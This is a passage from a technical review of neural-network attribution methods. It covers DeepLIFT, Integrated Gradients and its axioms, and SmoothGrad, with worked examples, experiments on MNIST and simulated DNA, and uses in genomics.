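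This matters for noise as well as saturation, because the gradient maps of nearly identical photographs can differ when small changes push units across their thresholds. But the evidence on photographs was limited. Shrikumar and colleagues compared maps by eye for a VGG-16 network trained on 64-pixel pictures, and did not measure whether DeepLIFT's maps were more stable.

### RevealCancel

The Rescale rule can still leave out an input that matters. Consider a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

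$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \text{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$$

Let $i_1 = 5$ and $i_2 = 3$, with a reference of zero for both. The ReLU receives $5 - 3 = 2$ and returns 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 1, and the inputs contribute 5 and −3 to its output. The final output is $i_1$ minus the ReLU's output, so $i_1$ gets $5 - 5 = 0$ and $i_2$ gets $0 - (-3) = 3$. Rescale therefore attributes the whole output to $i_2$, the smaller input, although setting either input to zero would make the output zero. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions.

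The RevealCancel rule, added in 2017, separates the positive and negative contributions to a unit's input, $p$ and $n$. It measures the effect of the positive part twice, once with the negative part absent and once with it present, and takes the average:

$$\Delta y^+ = \frac{[f(r + p) - f(r)] + [f(r + n + p) - f(r + n)]}{2}$$

Here $r$ is the unit's reference input. The formula for $\Delta y^-$ swaps the positive and negative parts. In the example, the positive part is 5 and the negative part is −3. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 5 on its own and by 2 after the negative part is added, which averages to $\Delta y^+ = 3.5$. The negative part has no effect on its own and lowers the output by 3 after the positive part is added, which averages to $\Delta y^- = -1.5$. The final scores are $5 - 3.5 = 1.5$ for $i_1$ and 1.5 for $i_2$.

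The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, credits each player with the average difference they make over all possible orders of joining. RevealCancel applies this rule to two groups at each unit, which takes much less computation than trying every order of the inputs. The Rescale rule approximates Shapley values more roughly. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, note that DeepLIFT's scores tend to drift away from Shapley values as they pass back through many nonlinear layers. They therefore used the Rescale rule only for the last few layers of an image classifier.

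RevealCancel can also create noise. Suppose a unit with a threshold of 10 receives +12 and −8 from different inputs. The net input is 4, so the unit stays off, as it did for the reference, and the Rescale rule gives the inputs a score of zero. RevealCancel also computes the output for the +12 alone, which would switch the unit on, and it assigns +1 to the positive inputs and −1 to the negative ones. Those scores are spurious if the inputs are only chance fluctuations.

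### Turning an 8 into a 3

The 2017 paper tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. The classifier was a convolutional network that was right on 99.2 per cent of the test images. The task was to make one digit look like another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, the paper subtracted each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8" and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them (20 per cent of the image). It then measured how far the classifier's log-odds had moved from "8" towards "3", and repeated the test on 1,000 test images of the original digit.

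This test produces more realistic images than most removal tests. An 8 without its left-hand strokes looks like a 3, whereas a photograph with part of it blacked out looks unlike any real photograph. But the test favours methods that measure differences from black, because erasing a pixel sets it to that reference value. It can also only test changes that remove ink.

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backpropagation-based methods. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative gradients and so cannot easily tell the classes apart. Surprisingly, Integrated Gradients, which avoids saturation by averaging gradients along a path from the reference, did only about as well as gradient × input. Using ten steps instead of five made little difference. The DeepLIFT team inferred that saturation and threshold jumps were uncommon on MNIST.

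If that is right, the experiment provides very little evidence about whether DeepLIFT fixes saturation, because there was little saturation to fix. Results got worse when the Rescale rule replaced RevealCancel on various layers, so the advantage seems to have come from handling positive and negative contributions separately rather than from fixing saturation, the problem that motivated the method.

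### Planted DNA motifs

The other experiment used simulated DNA. A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Proteins that regulate genes attach to short patterns in it called motifs, which vary slightly between occurrences. In 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues had shown one sequence in which DeepLIFT highlighted both planted motifs and gradient × input missed one. The 2017 experiment was much larger.

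Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies each of the motifs of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. They trained one network to predict whether a sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained the GATA1 motif, and whether it contained the TAL1 motif.

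For each test sequence, they found the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the importance each method gave them. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores for the TAL1 question and low scores for the GATA1 question. Strong matches should score higher than weak ones. For the question about both motifs, matches to either motif should score higher when the other motif is also present, because neither is enough alone.

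The 2017 paper reports these results:

- Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input gave TAL1 positive importance for the GATA1 question. It also failed to show that the two motifs worked together.
- Both that method and gradient × input jumped suddenly once a match reached a certain strength, then barely distinguished stronger matches from weaker ones. In one sequence the letters CAGTTG, a chance near-miss for TAL1's CAGATG, could get undue importance. This is the threshold problem in a trained network.
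- Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less for the question about both motifs. RevealCancel never did.

We would expect the last result from the $\min$ example, since "both present" is also limited by whichever input is weaker. However, applying RevealCancel to every layer gave noisy results. The results were cleanest with RevealCancel only on the final fully connected layer and the Rescale rule on the convolutional layers, where a unit that stays off has probably just failed to find its motif.

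The planted motifs make this much stronger evidence than a comparison of heatmaps by eye. They are still an imperfect ground truth, because a network may learn only part of a motif, and a faithful map would then not highlight the rest. The team also compared its three versions of DeepLIFT on the same simulation, so the success of the mixture needed to be confirmed elsewhere.

Many DeepLIFT users do not get that mixture. According to Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the documentation for the inventors' software, the popular alternatives (DeepSHAP, DeepExplain and Captum) all lack RevealCancel, which is hard to add to software that works by altering the gradient calculation. For the basic network layers, DeepSHAP and DeepExplain compute the same scores as the Rescale rule, so their users get the fix for saturation but not the version that did best on MNIST and on the question about both motifs.

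### Why genomics adopted it

Networks in genomics take a stretch of DNA and predict a laboratory measurement, such as how much of a protein binds there. One way to find the important letters is to change each one in turn and see how the prediction changes. That takes three runs per letter, or 6,000 for a sequence of 2,000 letters, while DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass for each reference. Changing one letter at a time also misses redundant motifs, just as deleting one input did in the saturated network.

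Biologists can also compare the maps with the motifs of many proteins, which they have catalogued from laboratory experiments. No similar catalogue exists for the pixels that identify an object in an image. Researchers usually run DeepLIFT on many sequences, then use a program called TF-MoDISco to group similar high-scoring stretches into motifs, which they compare with known ones. *Distinctive DNA sequence features define epigenetic longevity of inflammatory memory* (2026) followed this workflow to find which proteins might open up DNA during inflammation.

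JASPAR, a long-running public database of motifs, now applies DeepLIFT on a large scale. In *JASPAR 2026*, Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues (2025) trained 1,259 networks on human protein-binding data and used DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco to extract 353 motif patterns for 240 proteins. They kept patterns supported by independent test-tube experiments. This filter makes the published motifs more trustworthy, but it cannot show how often DeepLIFT fails, because it removes DeepLIFT's failures along with the networks' own mistakes.

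Other groups look for agreement between networks or with further measurements. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (2025) accepted motifs by hand if they resembled known ones and the protein left a sharp footprint at their sites in the binding data. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (2026) excluded a motif for the protein Oct4, found in networks trained on mouse stem cells, because it did not appear reliably across networks trained on different portions of the data and had only 132 sites, with poor footprints.

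Researchers can also use a map to design an experiment on the network. *ChromBPNet* (2025) used scores from its networks to find a combined motif for the proteins FOS and TEAD, then varied the spacing between the motif's two halves. The predicted effect was strongly cooperative only at a spacing of six letters. This checks the interaction through the network's predictions, without relying on the map that led to it.

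### Noise from directions the data never takes

DNA also has a source of gradient noise that photographs do not. Each letter enters the network as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The four numbers always add up to 1, and the set of all non-negative points that do so is a simplex, a flat region inside the four-dimensional space.

In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) observed that training never constrains the network's behavior off the simplex. For example, raising all four numbers together produces an input that no DNA sequence can have. The network can respond to this input in any way and still predict correctly on real DNA, but the gradient includes that response.

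At each position, their correction subtracts the average of the four gradients from each gradient. Suppose the gradients for A, C, G and T are 5, 4, 4 and 3. The average is 4, so the corrected values are 1, 0, 0 and −1. If the letter present is an A, its gradient × input score falls from 5 to 1, because most of the original score came from a direction in which DNA cannot vary.

The angle between the gradient and the simplex shows how large this component is. It is about 80 degrees in the example above. In the networks they trained, the angle was above 60 degrees at about 5 to 15 per cent of positions and above 30 degrees at 20 to 40 per cent. Starting training from larger random weights made the problem worse, which fits the idea that the component is left over from initialisation.

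To test the correction, Majdandzic and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 20,000 simulated sequences with planted motifs, training each kind 50 times from different random starts. The corrected maps consistently matched the planted motifs better than the uncorrected ones did. This held for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients (a version of Integrated Gradients averaged over many baselines). Real binding data had no known correct answer, so they used the average map of 50 networks as a stand-in, and the correction again helped most where the angle was large. The sample maps from several well-known genomic networks are weaker evidence, because the researchers picked sequences in which the correction looked convincing. They also warn that the correction removes only this one kind of noise.

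They did not test DeepLIFT, but the algebra shows when off-simplex effects can distort its scores. If the reference is another DNA sequence, the four differences between the input and the reference at each position add up to zero. Adding the same amount to all four multipliers therefore leaves the position's total score unchanged, so the off-simplex part cancels. It does not cancel with an all-zeros reference, which is itself off the simplex.

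Shrikumar and colleagues had already dealt with this in 2016, though their stated reason was to stop some positions from getting systematically inflated or deflated scores. Before using an all-zeros reference, they subtracted the average of the four first-layer weights at each position from each of those weights, and adjusted the bias to compensate. This leaves every prediction on real DNA unchanged and subtracts the average from the four gradients at each position, as the 2023 correction does.

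### What the reference leaves open

DeepLIFT explains how the network's output differs from its output on a reference input, so the scores depend on the reference the user chooses. With a black reference, it gives black pixels a score of zero, as gradient × input does. Kundaje Lab advises choosing a reference that keeps the properties the user does not care about and scrambles the ones of interest, but calls the best choice an open problem. On a network trained on small colour photographs, using a blurred copy of the image as the reference highlighted the outlines of objects, while a black reference gave more confusing maps, possibly because they also marked colour. The clearer outlines do not show that the blurred reference is more faithful, because if the network uses colour, a reference that keeps the colours will hide that.

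In genomics, the common reference is a set of shuffled copies of the input sequence. The shuffling preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs but breaks up the motifs. *Tutorial A3* from tangermeme, a software library for genomic networks, shows why one copy is not enough. Wherever the shuffled sequence has the same letter as the original, the score is zero by definition, even in the middle of a motif. In the tutorial's example, the scores for two planted copies of one motif became more similar as the number of references rose from 1 to 50, though each added reference made less difference.

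The library also checks automatically that the scores add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the reference. This catches programming errors, such as a mishandled layer, but a correct calculation will pass the check with any reference. The library's developer doubts that anyone knows which reference is best, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate one.

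## Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients scores a pixel by averaging its gradient over a series of images that run from a baseline to the photograph. Like DeepLIFT, it uses the baseline to avoid saturation. DeepLIFT replaces the slope at every unit, while Integrated Gradients needs only ordinary gradients of the whole network, which any deep learning library can compute. Sundararajan and colleagues first described it in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* in 2016, and a year later they added axioms to justify it.

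### Gradients of darker photographs

Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients from their measurements of saturation. GoogleNet's output levelled off well before most photographs reached full brightness, so they looked at the gradients of darker copies, where the output was still rising. The ordinary gradient map for the photograph of the reflex camera was brightest in the background, but the gradients of the dark copies were much larger and lay mostly on the camera. At higher brightness, the region above the camera gained importance.

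They also found saturation in other kinds of network, including a language model that predicts the next word of a text. In 20 passages, they scaled the numbers representing the ten preceding words from zero to their full values, and the predicted probability was almost always flat by the end. In one sentence, the model gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53. The gradient for the word before it, "more", was −0.0009, while Integrated Gradients gave "more" a score of 0.66. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, the output was flat for only about the last tenth of the scaling.

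It is not obvious why gradients at darkened copies of a photograph should help explain the network's output for the original. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that scaling an input up from a baseline turns on the network's ReLUs one after another, so the path includes most of the activations that contribute to the final score.

### The path integral

Let $x$ be the input, $x'$ the baseline and $F$ the network's output for one class. The score of input element $i$ is

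$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for element $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the element's change from baseline to input. Gradient × input has the same form with a baseline of zero, but uses the slope at the input instead of the average.

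Completeness follows from the chain rule. The rate at which the output changes along the line is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. The gradient of a ReLU network does not exist at the boundaries between its linear pieces, but the result still holds as long as the line only crosses those boundaries.

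In practice, one computes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and takes the mean. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the sum of the scores within 5 per cent of the correct value, $F(x) - F(x')$, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the sum with this value and use more points if the two disagree. Integrated Gradients is much slower than DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass for each baseline.

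### Two small functions

Take $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, with a baseline of 0. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, as completeness requires. The plain gradient, gradient × input and LRP all gave 0. (With 20 points the approximation comes to 0.9, and with 300 points to 0.993.)

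The second function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Points on the line between them have the form $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so $x_1$ is the smaller input all along it. The slope is therefore always 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, which gives scores of 1 and 0. All the credit goes to the smaller input, as it did under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

The Shapley value instead gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. One argument for the integrated gradients result is that $x_1$ is the bottleneck, since raising $x_2$ further would not change the output.

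The same function shows that averaging along a line does not always make a map stable. A tiny change in the input, from $(1, 1.01)$ to $(1.01, 1)$, moves the whole score from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, proved more generally that the creases of ReLU and max functions can make the scores hypersensitive to the input.

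### From tests to axioms

The 2016 paper included two numerical comparisons of Integrated Gradients with the plain gradient. In the first, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the 5,000 highest-scored pixels, about a tenth of the image, in each of 150 random photographs. The class score dropped further with the pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients than with those ranked by the gradient. In the second, they took 100 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects and measured how much of each map fell inside the box. The share was larger for Integrated Gradients in 82 photographs, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points.

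Neither comparison shows how much of the advantage comes from fixing saturation. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the image's pixel values, while the rival map was the gradient alone, so some of the advantage could come from the multiplication. Testing by blacking out pixels also favors Integrated Gradients, which never gives black pixels any credit, because blacking out a pixel that is already black cannot lower the score. A comparison with gradient × input would have been fairer. The DeepLIFT team made that comparison in an experiment on digits, and Integrated Gradients did only about as well.

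Sundararajan and colleagues doubted such tests for different reasons. Deleting pixels produces an image unlike any in the training data, and a map that highlights pixels outside the object's bounding box may still correctly show what the network used, as seemed to be the case for a butterfly on a leaf. By 2017 they had concluded that no test they could think of would distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or damaged data. So they dropped the numerical comparisons and asked which properties any reasonable method must have.

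The 2017 paper includes some useful applications. In a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the name "Charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several carbon atoms in one molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to the architecture, which could not distinguish atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond. The map looked wrong but was faithful to the network, though the plain gradient would also have given those atoms equal scores.

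### The axioms

The first axiom, sensitivity, says that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom on $f$ at $x = 2$. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because features that match the baseline always get zero, so by completeness the score of the one feature that differs equals the whole change in the output.

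Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, whatever their internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two small networks:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$G(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and both networks then return 0. They are therefore the same function. At $(3, 1)$ both return 1, and with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ the scores are:

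| Method | Scores for $F$ | Scores for $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

DeepLIFT gives the networks different attributions because $G$ subtracts the 1 inside an inner ReLU. When $x_1$ increases by 3, that ReLU's output increases by only 2, and DeepLIFT attributes the loss to $x_1$ alone. In $F$, the loss happens at the outer ReLU, so DeepLIFT divides it between both inputs.

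Sundararajan and colleagues make the same objection to LRP, but whether it holds depends on the version of LRP. If LRP assigns no relevance to the biases, it gives the same two results as DeepLIFT. If it assigns the biases their share, its basic rule equals gradient × input, which is (3, −1) for both networks.

The argument for this axiom is that training can arrive at either set of weights by chance, and that chance should not change the explanation. This is persuasive if the explanation is meant to show how the output depends on the input, but less so if it is meant to show how the network computes the output, since $F$ and $G$ take different steps.

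Three more axioms complete the argument. Linearity requires that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any input that does not affect the function's output. Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that can be swapped without changing the function's output, provided they have equal values in both the example being explained and the baseline.

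### The uniqueness claim and its repair

Integrated Gradients integrates each element's slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Integrating along any other path between them gives another attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues call all of these path methods, and every path method satisfies completeness. Their 2017 paper claims that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness together, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

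The first claim came from economics, where Eric Friedman proved a theorem in 2004 about dividing the cost of a shared project among its users. A straight path corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method, a known way of dividing that cost. The paper also acknowledges an exception, since averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can satisfy every axiom on the list. It rejects the Shapley value because the pixels of a 100 × 100 image can be switched on in 10,000! different orders, and because switching them on one at a time creates mixtures of image and baseline unlike anything in the training data.

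Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem does not apply to neural networks. In his setting, more demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share can be negative. A neural network's output can fall when an input increases, so negative scores have to be allowed, and this also allows paths that double back.

Some paths give misleading scores, as the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ shows. One such path starts at $(0, 0)$, goes once around the edge of the unit square through $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ back to $(0, 0)$, and then goes through $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Integrating the slopes along this path gives $x_1$ a score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2. The scores add up correctly to 1, and the method satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom. But increasing either input never lowers the product, so a negative score for $x_1$ makes no sense. Integrated Gradients gives each input 0.5.

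The repair is an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from their baseline to their actual values. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, with this axiom added, every method that satisfies the axioms is an average over paths that never double back. They found the same gap in two other papers that had borrowed from the cost-sharing literature. The forum post *Interpretability*, which uses Integrated Gradients to measure how one layer of a network influences another, also starts from Friedman's theorem and probably needs the same repair.

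The symmetry claim also had a gap, which Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021. Symmetry restricts a path only when two inputs have equal values in both the image and the baseline. A method can follow the straight line in those cases, take a different path in all others, and still satisfy the axiom.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) closed this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that changing an input's units does not change the scores. A model that takes a temperature in Fahrenheit and the same model adapted to Celsius should give that temperature the same score. Among paths that never double back, only the straight line satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

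They also give three characterisations that do not start by assuming a path method. One uses proportionality, which requires each input's score to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. Another requires that if one input's slope is never greater than another's anywhere between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of change must not be greater either.

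The last characterization starts from products of powers, such as $x_1^{100} x_2$. At $(2, 2)$, the Shapley value gives each input half of the output, while Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, because $x_1$ is 100 of the 101 factors. If a method divides every such product in proportion to the exponents, and its scores for a smooth function are the limit of its scores for the function's Taylor approximations, it must be Integrated Gradients.

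The mathematics is now sound, except in one edge case. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient anywhere on the line from zero to $(1, 1)$, so the method gives no answer there. The case for the axioms is weaker, and being the only method that satisfies them is an advantage only to people who want those properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more sense for investors than for inputs to a model, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best.

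### The saturated part of the path

The intuition behind Integrated Gradients is that the useful gradients come from the part of the path where the output rises, so the flat part should add little. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested this on three ImageNet classifiers in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* and found that the flat part often contributed more than the rising part.

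They cut the path at the point where the class score had made 90 per cent of its total change, and computed a separate map for each piece. On average over 2,500 photographs, Inception-v3 reached that point after 28 per cent of the path, ResNet-50 after 38 per cent and VGG-19 after 49 per cent. They added up the absolute values of the scores in each map. If the intuition were right, the total for the later map would be much smaller.

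| Network | Size of later map relative to earlier map | Same ratio with the cut at 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.54 | 1.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| VGG-19 | 1.82 | 0.80 |

For Inception-v3, the last tenth of the rise in the class score accounted for more than two thirds of the combined size of the two maps. The complete map also resembled the later map (cosine similarity 0.88) more closely than the earlier one (0.63).

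This does not contradict completeness, which fixes only the sum of the scores. Suppose two pixels brighten together, one with a slope of 5 and the other with a slope of −5. The output stays flat, but over a tenth of the path the pixels accumulate scores of 0.5 and −0.5. In the one-ReLU function, the flat part added nothing to the scores because the slope itself was zero. In a real network, the output can be flat because large slopes cancel, and those slopes still add to each pixel's score.

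As a remedy, Miglani and colleagues proposed Split Integrated Gradients, which stops at the cut and keeps only the earlier map. This map looked less noisy and did better on their two measures. For the first measure, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the baseline's uniform grey, did the same separately for the lowest-ranked, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the class score, where larger is better. On Inception-v3 the area was 0.284 for the earlier map, 0.249 for the complete map and 0.157 for the later one. On the second measure, small random changes to the photograph altered the earlier map least. The order was the same on the other two networks. But the first measure depends on images with pixels removed, a kind of evidence that Sundararajan and colleagues had distrusted, and the gain over the complete map was modest.

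The finding also applies to class scores, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues used the softmax probability $p$, whose gradient includes the gradient of the class score multiplied by $p(1 - p)$. At $p = 0.99$ that factor is about 0.01, so the saturated gradients become much smaller when the network is confident. This may be why the gradients for the reflex camera were nearly zero at full brightness. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output along the path to see how much of it is flat.

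Two later methods try to fix the same problem. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the part of the path where the class score changes fastest, and *IG2* (2024) changes both the path and the baseline.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients avoids the saturation problem only if the baseline lies outside the flat region around the input. For $f$ at $x = 2$, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, but a baseline of 1.5 gives a score of 0 because $f$ is flat between 1.5 and 2.

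With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit, as with gradient × input and DeepLIFT. In 2020 Sturmfels and colleagues examined alternative baselines such as blurred images and random noise. Multiplying by $x_i - x'_i$ also copies the photograph's outlines into the map, which may be why outlines remain visible even when the network's weights are scrambled.

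Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a class score near zero and contains no signal. The first condition is not enough, because one can alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and a map computed from that baseline would include traces of the altered microscope. But an image of random noise meets both conditions as well as a black one does. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly, which is an argument from visual appeal.

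In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to all the input data. They showed that many attribution methods then gave misleading maps, even though this preprocessing step has no effect on the model. They proposed requiring input invariance, meaning that a map should respond to such a change only if the model does.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depends on whether the baseline shifts with the inputs. Suppose we add 1 to every input of $f$ and adjust the network to compensate, giving $g(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(2 - x)$. The old input of 2 is now 3, and the output is still 1. If the baseline also moves from 0 to 1, the score is still 1. If it stays at 0, the output at the baseline is −1 and the score becomes 2. The score changes even though the model behaves the same, because an input of 0 to $g$ corresponds to an input of −1 to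 $f$.

This failure does not violate affine scale invariance, because that axiom covers only the first case, where the baseline moves too. The practical danger is software that uses zero as the default baseline, since zero can mean black, grey or the average training image, depending on the preprocessing.

### What complete and linear methods cannot tell

The most serious objection concerns completeness itself. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, final version 2024) that methods with completeness and linearity can fail to beat random guessing on some simple questions about a model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

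The questions are about what happens near the actual input. A loan applicant might ask whether the output would rise if their credit score rose a little, and an engineer might ask whether the output responds at all to a watermark on an X-ray.

One input is enough to see the difficulty. Each of these functions is 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, so completeness gives $x$ a score of 1 in every case:

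| Function | Score at $x = 2$ | Slope at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x / 2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $2x - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | 1 | −1 |

Raising $x$ slightly leaves the first output unchanged, increases the second and decreases the third. The plain gradient reflects these differences, but the score is the same for all three functions. The first function is the standard example of the gradient's failure, yet its zero gradient correctly describes the effect of raising $x$ slightly.

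Linearity extends the problem to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues define linearity more narrowly than the 2017 paper does. Under their definition, if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Completeness then requires that score to equal the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, so the table applies to each feature separately.

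To define "no better than guessing" exactly, they consider a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "rising here" and "falling here". They measure the user's accuracy on each description by the worst case over all models that fit it. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rising" with probability 0.7 is right 70 per cent of the time for every rising model and 30 per cent for every falling one, which adds up to 100. The theorem shows that no user of a complete and linear method can be guaranteed a higher total.

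It rests on two assumptions. First, the baseline must have some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image normally does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine almost any behaviour near the input with almost any behaviour further away. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this second condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't meet it, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

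Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, which answers the objection that a worst case over all possible networks may seem remote from the networks people train. They found these failures in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe in general, since a feature with a score of zero can still affect the output.

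The gradient still measures the effect of infinitesimal changes. For larger changes, one can alter the feature and run the model again, as many times as necessary, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that this direct approach can outperform more complex attribution methods. A user who knows more about the model's structure may also be able to draw conclusions that the theorem rules out in general. The theorem also does not prevent completeness from serving its original purpose, which is to divide the difference between two outputs among the inputs. However, that division should not be read as a prediction of what would happen if a feature changed.

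The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) inaccurately presents the result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that methods are bound to disagree. Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the problem is what users infer from the scores. The survey's practical advice is sounder. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and propose a checklist for stating them alongside the map. For Integrated Gradients, these include the baseline and the path.

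## SmoothGrad and the cause of the noise

SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps. It is meant to reduce speckle, and it averages over images close to the original, whereas Integrated Gradients averages along a path to a baseline. Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad after seeing the gradient at a single pixel change sharply between photographs that look identical. If these changes are accidents of the exact point where the gradient is computed, an average over nearby points should be more informative. Smilkov and colleagues could not show that the changes were accidents, and researchers have argued about the cause ever since.

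### The gradient of a blurred function

For an image $x$, a class $c$ and $n$ noisy copies, the map is

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each $\epsilon_k$ is a fresh set of random numbers, one for every input element, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The user chooses $\sigma$ and $n$. The method takes $n$ backward passes and does not change the network.

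Because the average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average, the map approaches the gradient of a blurred class score as $n$ grows. This blurred score is the mean of $S_c(x + \epsilon)$ over all possible noise. Sarpong and Commey note that this result is exact for any function whose gradient does not grow too fast, which includes ReLU networks. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a different function from the one the network computes.

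Take a straight line with a fine ripple on it:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

The output of $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01. But its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which oscillates between −9 and 11 with a period of about 0.006. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ multiplies the cosine term by $e^{-50}$, so the smoothed slope is almost exactly 1.

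The plain slope is more useful for very small changes in $x$, and the smoothed slope is more useful for larger ones. At $x = 0$ the plain slope is 11. Raising $x$ by 0.001 raises $f$ by 0.0094, which is close to the 0.011 predicted by the plain slope and far from the 0.001 predicted by the smoothed slope. Raising $x$ by 0.1 raises $f$ by 0.095, which is close to the smoothed slope's prediction of 0.1 and far from the plain slope's 1.1.

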